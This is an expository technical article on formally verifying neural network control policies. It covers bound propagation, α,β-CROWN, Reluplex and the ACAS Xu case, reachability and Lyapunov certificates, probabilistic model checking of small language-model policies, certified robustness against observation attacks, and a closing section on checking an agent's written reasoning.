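Training against attacks, or testing with them, can't show that no successful attack remains. A verifier can show this for a single decision of a small enough network, once someone has stated exactly which inputs and outputs are at issue. Given a network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of unsafe outputs, the question is whether

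$$\exists x\in X:\; f(x)\in Y$$

If such an $x$ exists, it is a counterexample. If none exists, the network decides safely on every input in $X$.

Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. It concerns only what the policy does with one observation, so it needs no model of the environment, and general-purpose neural network verifiers work on control policies. Proving that a whole run of such decisions stays safe is a separate, harder problem.

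### Bounding the output

Suppose a braking policy reads the distance $x$ to an obstacle and computes its margin for braking over driving on:

$$m=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)-0.2$$

A ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The policy brakes if the margin $m$ is positive, so $Y$ contains every margin of 0 or less. $X$ is the set of distances from 0.8 to 1.2. Both ReLUs have positive inputs on this set, so the true margin is $x-(x-0.5)-0.2=0.3$ for every distance in $X$.

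In a large network, nobody can see this by inspection. The simplest automatic method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each part of the network in turn. Here the first ReLU lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7, so the margin is at least $0.8-0.7-0.2=-0.1$. This negative bound doesn't show whether the decision is safe, because it combines the first ReLU's value at $x=0.8$ with the second's at $x=1.2$, and no single input produces both.

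The remedy is to split $X$ and bound each part separately.

| Inputs | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Lower bound on margin | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The bound is positive on both halves, which together cover $X$, so this proves that the policy brakes at every distance from 0.8 to 1.2.

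Bounds of this kind over-approximate the network's outputs. If the over-approximation does not overlap $Y$, the network is safe on $X$. If it lies only partly inside $Y$, the network may be safe or unsafe. Proving that the policy is unsafe requires either an input in $X$ that leads to an unsafe output or an over-approximation that lies wholly inside $Y$, which shows that every input in $X$ leads to an unsafe output.

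At $x=0.1$ the margin is $0.1-0-0.2=-0.1$, and the policy drives on with the obstacle almost touching it. This unsafe decision doesn't contradict the proof, because $0.1$ lies outside $X$.

Splitting takes more computation as $X$ grows. For distances above 0.5, the interval bound in this example equals 0.3 minus the width of the piece, so every piece must be narrower than 0.3. A range of 10 therefore needs 34 pieces. If a policy had five inputs and each had to be split into 34 pieces, the verifier would have to check $34^5$ boxes, or about 45 million.

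### Linear bounds and α,β-CROWN

A verifier can get better bounds, and so need fewer splits, by passing linear expressions in the input, rather than two numbers, through the network. These expressions preserve the relationships between the parts. On the original $X$, both ReLUs are certain to be active (to have a positive input), so the verifier can replace them with $x$ and $x-0.5$. The $x$ cancels, and the bound is exactly 0.3 without any splitting.

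When a ReLU may be either active or inactive, the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. Take distances from 0.3 to 0.9. The second ReLU's input, $x-0.5$, then runs from −0.2 to 0.4 and its output from 0 to 0.4. The straight line between those end points lies on or above the ReLU everywhere in between, which gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)\le\tfrac23(x-0.3),\qquad m\ge x-\tfrac23(x-0.3)-0.2=\tfrac{x}{3}$$

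The smallest value of $x/3$ on this range is 0.1, so the policy always brakes. Interval bounds would have given $0.3-0.4-0.2=-0.3$.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with splitting. The tool computes a linear lower bound on the quantity that must stay positive, then finds the bound's smallest value on the set. If that value is positive, the set is safe. Otherwise the tool splits the set and repeats the calculation on each part, where the bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or, if it runs out of time, "unknown".

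The α and β stand for two refinements. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below a ReLU, and the α part adjusts these slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. The β part handles splits on a ReLU instead of an input. The tool treats the ReLU's active and inactive cases separately and builds each assumption into the bounds. Splitting on ReLUs helps with images, which have thousands of inputs, too many to split one by one.

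### Searching with a solver

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which ReLUs are active. A solver could therefore search every combination of active and inactive ReLUs for a counterexample, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. But $n$ ReLUs have $2^n$ combinations, which is more than $10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method so that it seldom has to consider both the active and inactive cases of a ReLU. The algorithm gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. It first satisfies the linear constraints, then repairs the mismatched ReLUs. A repair may break a linear constraint again, so the algorithm repeats these steps. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to test robustness, describes this as solving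 the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLUs lazily.

In the braking example, widen $X$ to all distances from 0 to 1.2 and let $q$ be the second ReLU's output. The first ReLU is simply $x$, so the search is for values with $x-q-0.2\le 0$. It might go as follows:

1. The values $x=0.6$ and $q=0.4$ satisfy the inequality, but $q$ should be 0.1.
2. Correcting $q$ raises the margin to 0.3, so the search lowers $x$ to 0.3, which brings the margin back to 0.
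3. At $x=0.3$ the correct $q$ is 0, and the margin rises to 0.1.
4. Lowering $x$ to 0.2 gives a margin of 0 with the correct $q$.

The policy doesn't brake at 0.2, so the search has found a counterexample without splitting. On the original $X$, from 0.8 to 1.2, the second ReLU's input is at least 0.3, so the ReLU must be active. The margin is then 0.3 for every $x$, which contradicts the inequality and completes the proof.

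If repairs don't settle a ReLU, Reluplex splits it into its two cases. Katz's team found that splitting worked best after five repairs of the same ReLU. Each split also tightens the limits on other variables, and after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, these limits often settled all the rest. In a test of eight simple questions about aircraft networks, Reluplex answered all of them, in 2 to 93 seconds each. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none within four hours, and the best of the other solvers answered three.

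Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Marzari and colleagues class it as both sound and complete, and it also handles convolutional networks.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. Its designers had calculated a policy by solving a partially observable decision process and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes. Aircraft hardware has little room for such a table, so they replaced it with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

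Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds, and it outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

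The table lists the ten properties that Katz's team checked. Times are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays under a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 |
| The same: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
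| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 proofs | 7.8 |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear" | 42 | 42 proofs | 3.5 |
| Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5.4 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proof | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
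| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proof | 28 |
| Far-away intruder, in a second network: "clear" | 1 | Proof | 5.5 |

The counterexample in the eighth row exposed a real fault in the network, which gave an advisory for one input that disagreed with the original table. Signs of the problem had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the second row arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is far away. The developers judged this behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in the specification, not the networks.

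Katz's team also checked whether small changes in the inputs could alter one network's advisory at five points. At one point, they took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any input alters the advisory. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. At another point, a change of 0.05 could alter the advisory, but no change of 0.025 or less could.

These proofs cover only the advisories, and none shows that an aircraft following them avoids a collision. The algorithm is sound in theory, but the software used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that the program is sound.

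### Why some questions take so long

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

The proof turns any such list into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes $1-C$. If a clause has the terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, the network computes

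$$y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big)$$

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values. With $n$ clauses, the sum reaches $n$ only if the inputs satisfy all of them, so a verifier that looks for an output of $n$ solves the 3-SAT problem.

The network must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The expression $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ does this if the specification requires it to be 0, since on that range it is 0 only at the two ends. (The expression that Katz's team printed for this purpose lets $x=0.5$ through, but the result holds with this correction.)

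No known algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem quickly as the problems grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A verifier that was fast on every network could be used as such an algorithm. Faster computers and better bounds therefore let a tool verify more networks, but some networks of moderate size will probably always take too long.

This limit applies to the worst case, and many practical questions are much easier. All 41 proofs for the first aircraft property took about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the $2^{300}$ combinations in a single network. The difficulty depends heavily on how many ReLUs remain undecided, which can vary between networks that compute the same function. The Relusplitter method uses this to produce test cases. It rewrites a network so that ReLUs that were certain to be active or inactive become undecided. The new network gives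 the same outputs but is harder to verify.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round, which α,β-CROWN won. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing was likely to lower a tool's score.

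The aircraft networks are now easy to verify. The competition checked the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 questions in all. Three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Some of these questions took days in 2017, though faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement.

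The networks entered in 2026 vary greatly in size, as this selection shows.

| Network | Type | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small flying robot, with a stability test | Fully connected | 275 |
| Sentence classifier | Fully connected | 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 |
| Small vision transformers | Transformer with convolutions | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | Convolutional, with shortcut connections | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
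| VGGNet16 image classifier | Convolutional | 138 million |

A network's size is a poor guide to how much a tool can prove about it. The tools faced only 18 questions about VGGNet16, and the easiest let an attacker change just one pixel. Some much smaller networks were harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 questions about a set of image classifiers whose training was meant to make them robust and provable. Across the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94 per cent. But the tools' developers proposed many of the problems and voted on which to include, so this figure doesn't indicate how well a verifier would do on a network chosen by someone else.

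Language models use transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound because transformers multiply and rescale quantities that all depend on the input. The two transformers in the vision transformer benchmark have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Both models classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The verification problems allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in a standard digital image.

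By comparison, Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that SecPO hardened against prompt injection, has 27 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as VGGNet16 and 350,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers. The most capable commercial models are probably much larger, though their developers seldom publish their sizes. A language model also runs its network once for every token it generates, so a proof about a single run would cover only one token of an answer.

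The competition includes a language problem, in which a network has to recognise, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Another model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers every point in the box but not the model that produces the numbers. A new rewording may also land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

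Work on larger language models has started. *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint cited by Ladner and colleagues, works towards a bounding method for large GPT models. No current tool comes near to proving how an email assistant will respond to every possible email, even if someone could write down which responses are unsafe.

### Measuring how much of a region is unsafe

A single counterexample shows that a policy is unsafe somewhere in $X$, but not whether it fails at one isolated point or almost everywhere. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measures the adversarial rate, which is the share of $X$ where the policy is unsafe. Their tool, ProVe, splits $X$ into pieces and bounds the outputs on each one until it can label nearly every piece safe or unsafe.

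Splitting the braking policy's input distances, from 0 to 1.2, into twelve pieces of width 0.1 is enough for a rough answer. Interval bounds show that the policy fails throughout the first two pieces and brakes throughout the last nine. Only the piece from 0.2 to 0.3 remains undecided. The unsafe share therefore lies between 2/12 and 3/12, and finer splitting would bring the upper bound closer to the true value of 1/6.

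Corsi's team used the method on policies that had passed extensive testing. In Jumping World, a simple grid game, an agent has to reach a target without moving into an obstacle. It has four sensors that detect obstacles in neighbouring cells, and it receives a noisy reading of its own position. The researchers tested 25 policies from five training runs for 500 episodes each, or about 120,000 actions per policy, and none of them collided with an obstacle.

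ProVe nevertheless found unsafe inputs for the policies from all five runs, with adversarial rates of 0.05 to 0.09. When the researchers retested the policies near these inputs, collisions occurred at rates of 1.1 to 2.1. Both ranges are presumably percentages. The ordinary tests probably missed these inputs because a policy mostly visits situations that its own actions lead to.

The unsafe inputs clustered in small regions that moved unpredictably as training continued. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy is still safe where an earlier version was, and has to repeat the verification after every round of training.

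Measuring the unsafe share is harder than looking for one counterexample, because an exact measurement also shows whether the share is zero. The problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest in the class of counting problems called #P. Corsi's team studied small policies, with two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each for the grid game and 64 each for a robot that navigates by lidar. A faster version of the tool estimates the share from samples and gives a probability that the estimate is right. It works badly when the share is below about 1 per cent, so the team used the full method for those cases.

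The adversarial rate weights every input in the region equally, so it measures the risk from random sensor noise better than it measures the risk from an attacker, who needs only one unsafe input.

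## Proving that a whole run stays safe

Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks give sensible advisories in particular situations, but safety requires two aircraft to stay apart for a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) also analysed how the aircraft move and found encounters that end in a collision even though the unmanned aircraft follows the networks' advice.

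A run can be unsafe even if each decision in it is safe on its own, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Suppose a verifier proves that a robot brakes whenever an obstacle is within 1.2 metres. If the robot travels at 3 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second each second, it needs 1.5 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle despite making the right decision at every step. Errors that are harmless at one step also accumulate. A robot that drifts 1 centimetre to the left at each step reaches a wall 30 centimetres away in 30 steps.

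A proof about a run therefore has to cover the policy and the environment together. Let $f$ give the next state from the current state and action. Under policy $\pi$, the state moves from $x$ to $g(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$. The methods below differ mainly in how much information about $f$ they require.

### Following the set of possible states

Reachability analysis starts from a set $S_0$ of possible starting states and computes the set of possible states after each step:

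$$S_{i+1}=\{f(x,\pi(x)) : x\in S_i\}$$

If none of the sets up to step $T$ contains a collision, no run that starts in $S_0$ collides within $T$ steps. If each new set also includes the results of every false observation and every push that the threat model allows, the proof covers all such attacks, including those that nobody has found.

The method needs equations for $f$, or at least reliable limits on it. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) treats exact sets as intractable for nonlinear systems controlled by neural networks, even when the equations are perfect. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one, often a box with a lower and upper limit for each variable. Li and colleagues describe how to do this with α,β-CROWN, which can bound $f$ and $\pi$ as a single function.

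The excess in each set carries over into the next. Suppose a robot is at position $x$, measured from the middle of a corridor, and its policy moves it halfway back to the middle at every step. Then $\pi(x)=-0.5x$ and $f(x,a)=x+a$. If the robot starts between −1 and 1, its true range halves at each step. But a tool that bounds the position and the movement separately gets −1 to 1 for the position and −0.5 to 0.5 for the movement, which add up to −1.5 to 1.5. This range is too wide because it allows for a robot on the far right moving further right, which this policy never does.

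| Step | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±58 |

With walls at −2 and 2, the proof fails at the second step, even though the robot is moving toward the middle. Linear bounds would remove the error here because the policy is linear, but with a real network some error usually remains at every step.

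One remedy is to bound several steps at once. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes two approaches: concrete reachability, which computes each set from the one before, and symbolic reachability, which treats a series of steps as one long function. The symbolic approach preserves relationships between steps, but the verifier has to solve a larger problem. According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the complexity of the exact sets grows with the number of ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. That number depends on the size of the starting set, the size of the network and the number of steps.

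Real robots also keep moving between decisions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) accounts for this motion by alternating two calculations. The first bounds the command the network may give. The second holds that command constant and uses the equations of motion to find where the robot could go before the next decision.

Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's states to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to find which earlier states could lead to them. Rounding can create collisions that wouldn't really happen, so whenever the proof failed they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also occur without rounding.

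### Regions that a run never leaves

Reachability covers a limited number of steps. A Lyapunov function can cover an unlimited number. It assigns each state a number $V(x)$, which behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If $x^*$ is the state the robot should settle in, the conditions are

$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ for } x\ne x^*,\qquad V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)$$

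for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Each step removes at least a share $\kappa$ of $V$, so the robot approaches $x^*$. Since $V$ never rises, a run that starts where $V$ is below some level $\rho$ also stays below it. An inequality about one step thus settles the whole run.

The conditions often hold only in part of the state space. Suppose the robot's position changes from $x$ to $x(0.5+0.5x^2)$ at each step, and let $V(x)=x^2$. Within 0.9 of the middle, $x=0$, the factor in brackets is at most 0.905, so $V$ falls by at least 18 per cent at each step. At $x=1.5$ the factor is 1.625, so the robot moves further from the middle.

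Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input, while the region where $V<\rho$ may have any shape. Li and colleagues therefore choose a box $B$ around the region and check that every $x$ in $B$ satisfies

$$V(x)\ge\rho\quad\text{or}\quad\big[\,V(g(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x)\in B\,\big]$$

In the example, a plain check that $V$ falls everywhere between −2 and 2 fails at 1.5. The new condition with $\rho=0.81$ exempts every position at least 0.9 away from the middle, and it holds.

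An attacker who pushes the robot can undo some of the fall in $V$. If the pushes add at most $\nu$ to $V$ per step, and the robot never leaves the box in a single step, it stays in the region as long as $\nu\le\kappa\rho$. This is because the policy lowers $V$ by at least $\kappa\rho$ per step at the edge of the region. Here the limit is 0.146 per step, and the proof covers any sequence of pushes within that limit.

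A barrier function proves only that the robot stays in a safe set, not that it settles anywhere. The function $h$ is zero on the edge of the set and positive inside. For a robot that moves continuously, where $f$ now gives the rate at which the state changes, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

for some positive $\alpha$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. If $h$ is the distance to a wall in metres and $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.1 from 20 centimetres. It can come ever closer but never reaches the wall. Such a function can also serve during operation, as a runtime check on each command.

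Both methods need a model of the dynamics and a suitable function. That function is hard to find by hand for a complicated robot, so researchers often train a neural network to act as $V$ or $h$. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) warns that training doesn't guarantee that the network has the required properties. A verifier must still check them over the whole region, so Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the burden of verification without removing it.

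A control Lyapunov function shows that in every state some command will lower $V$, so a controller can choose that command. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trained neural networks to act as these functions for systems subject to disturbances whose size may depend on the state. The study verified the networks by splitting the state space on a graphics processor, and tested the method on six simulated systems. Verification was much faster than with earlier approaches, but the computation it requires still grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

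### The chance of reaching a bad state

In a random environment, a guarantee that nothing ever goes wrong may be impossible. Probabilistic model checking computes the chance of failure instead. It needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition. Once a policy fixes the action in each state, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with known probabilities. The chance $p(s)$ of ever reaching a bad state from $s$ obeys

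$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}P\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)\,p(s')$$

with $p=1$ in bad states and $p=0$ in states from which no bad state is reachable. Suppose a robot on a bridge gets across with probability 0.90 at each step, stays where it is with probability 0.08 and falls off with probability 0.02. Then $p=0.02+0.08p$, which gives a 2.2 per cent chance that it ever falls.

Specifications can also concern the order of events, such as "train 2 arrives before train 1", which an ordinary return may not capture.

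A policy often reaches only a small fraction of the possible states, which makes the problem much smaller. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, modelled a factory in which four deep Q-networks each control a machine. The full decision process has 10.3 million states and 2 billion transitions, and the model checker Storm ran out of memory analysing it. The researchers then built a smaller model, starting from the initial state and adding only the states that could follow from the networks' chosen actions. This produced a chain of 11,629 states, from which Storm calculated that the machines finish their jobs with a probability of 58 per cent.

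They repeated the analysis with an attacker who uses the networks' gradients to change each number in an observation by up to 0.1. In the factory, the chance of running out of money rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent. In a railway task, the chance that at least one train fails to arrive rose from 1 to 10 per cent. Denoisers, which are networks trained to remove the attacker's changes, brought both figures back to their original values. But in a third task, where agents at a table share forks, runs with neither an attack nor a denoiser never ended in a clash over a fork or in starvation, while runs with the denoiser always did, even without an attack.

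These probabilities are exact for the modelled environment and this one attack. To cover every attack within the same limit, the model would need a separate transition for every false observation the attacker could choose, and the verifier would have to find the attacker's best strategy.

### Model checking language-model policies

This method needs only the policy's action in each state, not bounds on the network's internal computation, so it can be used with models far too large for the neural network verifiers described earlier. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to five open models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

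The tool turns each state into a prompt that describes the task and gives the current values, such as a taxi's position and remaining fuel. It converts the model's reply into an action, or uses a default action if the reply is invalid, and adds the states that action may lead to. Storm then computes the chance of failure. The proof therefore covers the model, its prompt and the program that reads its replies.

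The researchers used three small tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, an agent on a frozen 4×4 grid must reach a goal without falling through a hole, and a trader must not go bankrupt. On the ice, the agent moves as intended only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The table gives the probability of failure, with deep Q-networks for comparison.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
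|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No answer in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep Q-network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the ice is misleading because the specification only forbids falling in, and the policy never reaches the goal. It visits only 4 of the grid's cells, while any path to the goal passes through at least 7. The policy's Markov chain has 4 states and 10 transitions, exactly what results if the agent always tries to move up from the top row and slides back and forth along it.

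The taxi results aren't directly comparable either, because the language models were prompted only to reach the petrol station, while the deep Q-network had learned to carry passengers. The language models are also small by current standards, and the researchers didn't try to find the best prompts. The experiment shows that the method works on language models, but gives little idea of how safely a stronger one would act.

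The method requires memoryless decisions because a Markov chain's next step can depend only on its present state. If decisions also depended on earlier events, every possible history would need its own state. With three possible outcomes per step, 20 steps produce about 3.5 billion histories. The model must also give the same reply to the same prompt, which the researchers ensured by fixing its random seed, so the result doesn't apply to a model that samples its replies freely.

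The state space must be small because the tool queries the model once for every state it reaches. Llama took about a second per state in the trading task, and at that speed 10 million states would take nearly four months. An email assistant meets none of these conditions. It acts on a whole conversation, every possible email is a different state, and nobody knows how likely each email is to arrive. The prompts in the three tasks contain only numbers in a fixed sentence, so an attacker has nowhere to insert an instruction.

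### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with a policy that is easier to analyse. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree maps a state to an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether a pole leans more than 3 degrees to the right.

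If the tree learned only from runs of the network, its first mistake could take it to a state it had never seen. VIPER therefore lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on the enlarged collection. It also gives more weight to states where a mistake is expensive:

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the network's estimate of the return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate of the return after taking action $a$ there. The weight is 0.1 if the best and worst actions have estimated returns of 10 and 9.9, but 10 if the estimates are 10 and 0. A small tree's few splits therefore go to the states where the choice of action matters.

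A decision tree takes the same action throughout each region defined by its tests, so an ordinary solver can follow the dynamics from region to region if it has equations for the environment. Bastani's team verified trees for a simplified version of Pong and for balancing a pole on a cart. They also checked how far an observation could move before a tree changed its action, which guarantees that smaller disturbances won't change it.

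The proof covers only the tree, not the network it imitates, so the developer has to deploy the tree. That works when a few measurements describe the state well. For the Atari version of Pong, the tree received positions and speeds extracted from the screen instead of raw pixels. A small tree can't replace a language model that reads arbitrary text.

### Guaranteed return under attack

When the equations of the environment are unknown, a developer may still be able to run the policy many times in a simulator. Some certificates use these runs to guarantee a minimum average return while an attacker alters the observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends a line of work that began with guarantees for single actions and for the expected return.

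Most of these methods add random noise to each observation before the policy sees it. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy observations look much the same with and without the attack, so the attacker can't shift the average result by much. The guarantee applies to the policy with noise, which may perform worse than the original when nobody attacks.

CROP, which Wu and colleagues published in 2022, can certify a single action. It averages each action's estimated value over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best action stays the same for every change to the observation smaller than

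$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.1$, $q_1=0.8$ and $q_2=0.4$, this gives 0.055. CROP can also bound the return of a whole run, either from many noisy runs or by searching through the actions an attacker could provoke.

Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021, certifies whole runs and allows the attacker to adapt from step to step. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the attacker's changes over the entire run, combined as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability $p$ without an attack, it succeeds under attack with a probability of at least

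$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

A policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time is guaranteed a success rate of at least 74 per cent when $\varepsilon=\sigma$, but only 36 per cent when $\varepsilon=2\sigma$. Kumar's team constructed a case in which an attacker lowers the success rate to exactly this bound, so no better bound can be derived from $p$ alone. The true worst case for a particular policy may be much milder. Because the limit $\varepsilon$ covers the whole run, an attacker who makes equal-sized changes at each of 100 steps can change each observation by only a tenth of $\varepsilon$.

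An average can conceal disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang therefore certify a measure that penalises variable returns:

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],\qquad \beta<0$$

where $R$ is the return of a run. With $\beta=-0.4$, a policy that always earns 5 scores 5, while a policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability scores 1.7. The certified number is a floor under this score, so single runs can still end badly.

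The 2026 paper computes the floor by bounding how far an attack can change the distribution of noisy observations, then finding the worst score that any distribution within that distance could produce. The average this requires is estimated from simulated runs, with a safety margin added so that the floor is valid with at least 99 per cent confidence. With 10,000 runs, the margin would be 1.6 per cent of the range of the averaged quantity. The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar's team proved for their own certificate that it is enough to consider an attack concentrated at the start, but the 2026 paper assumes this for its new measure.

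The tests covered a simulated lunar lander, the cart and pole, and a machine that needs maintenance as it wears out. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified floors than those trained on the average return, especially against larger attacks. For the lander, the floor rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The maintenance task suggests why. Risk-averse policies repaired the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading was less likely to make them miss a necessary repair. However, the most cautious ones spent money on repairs that could have waited.

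The paper doesn't compare these floors with the results of real attacks, so the gap between them is unknown. For large attacks, the guarantee must be weak. When the attacker's limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the bound on the total variation distance is

$$2\,\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

With a noise standard deviation of 0.05 for the lander, the bound is 0.38 for $\varepsilon=0.05$, 0.68 for 0.1 and 0.997 for 0.3. The tests used $\varepsilon$ values up to 1. At 0.3, the attacked and normal observations may hardly overlap, and the certificate can guarantee little more than the lowest possible score. More noise would strengthen the guarantee but make the spacecraft harder to land.

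## Checking the written reasoning of a language-model agent

Model checking can't cover an email assistant, but the assistant often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a solver can check that reasoning. Each check covers only the reasoning behind one action, so a developer who relies on this method has to repeat the check for every action the assistant takes.

Suppose a language-model agent handles refunds for a shop. A customer emails to request one, and the agent writes, "Refunds under £50 need no approval. This refund is £40. So I may pay it."

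### Turning sentences into a proof

A language model first translates the argument into logical formulas. If $r$ is the refund, the premises are

$$\begin{aligned}
&\forall x:\ \mathrm{amount}(x)<50\ \rightarrow\ \neg\,\mathrm{NeedsApproval}(x)\\
&\mathrm{amount}(r)=40\\
&\forall x:\ \neg\,\mathrm{NeedsApproval}(x)\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{MayPay}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

and the conclusion is $\mathrm{MayPay}(r)$. The agent never wrote the last premise, that it may pay any refund that needs no approval, but the conclusion depends on it. Once it is written down, a person can see that it might be wrong, for example if the shop refuses refunds after 30 days.

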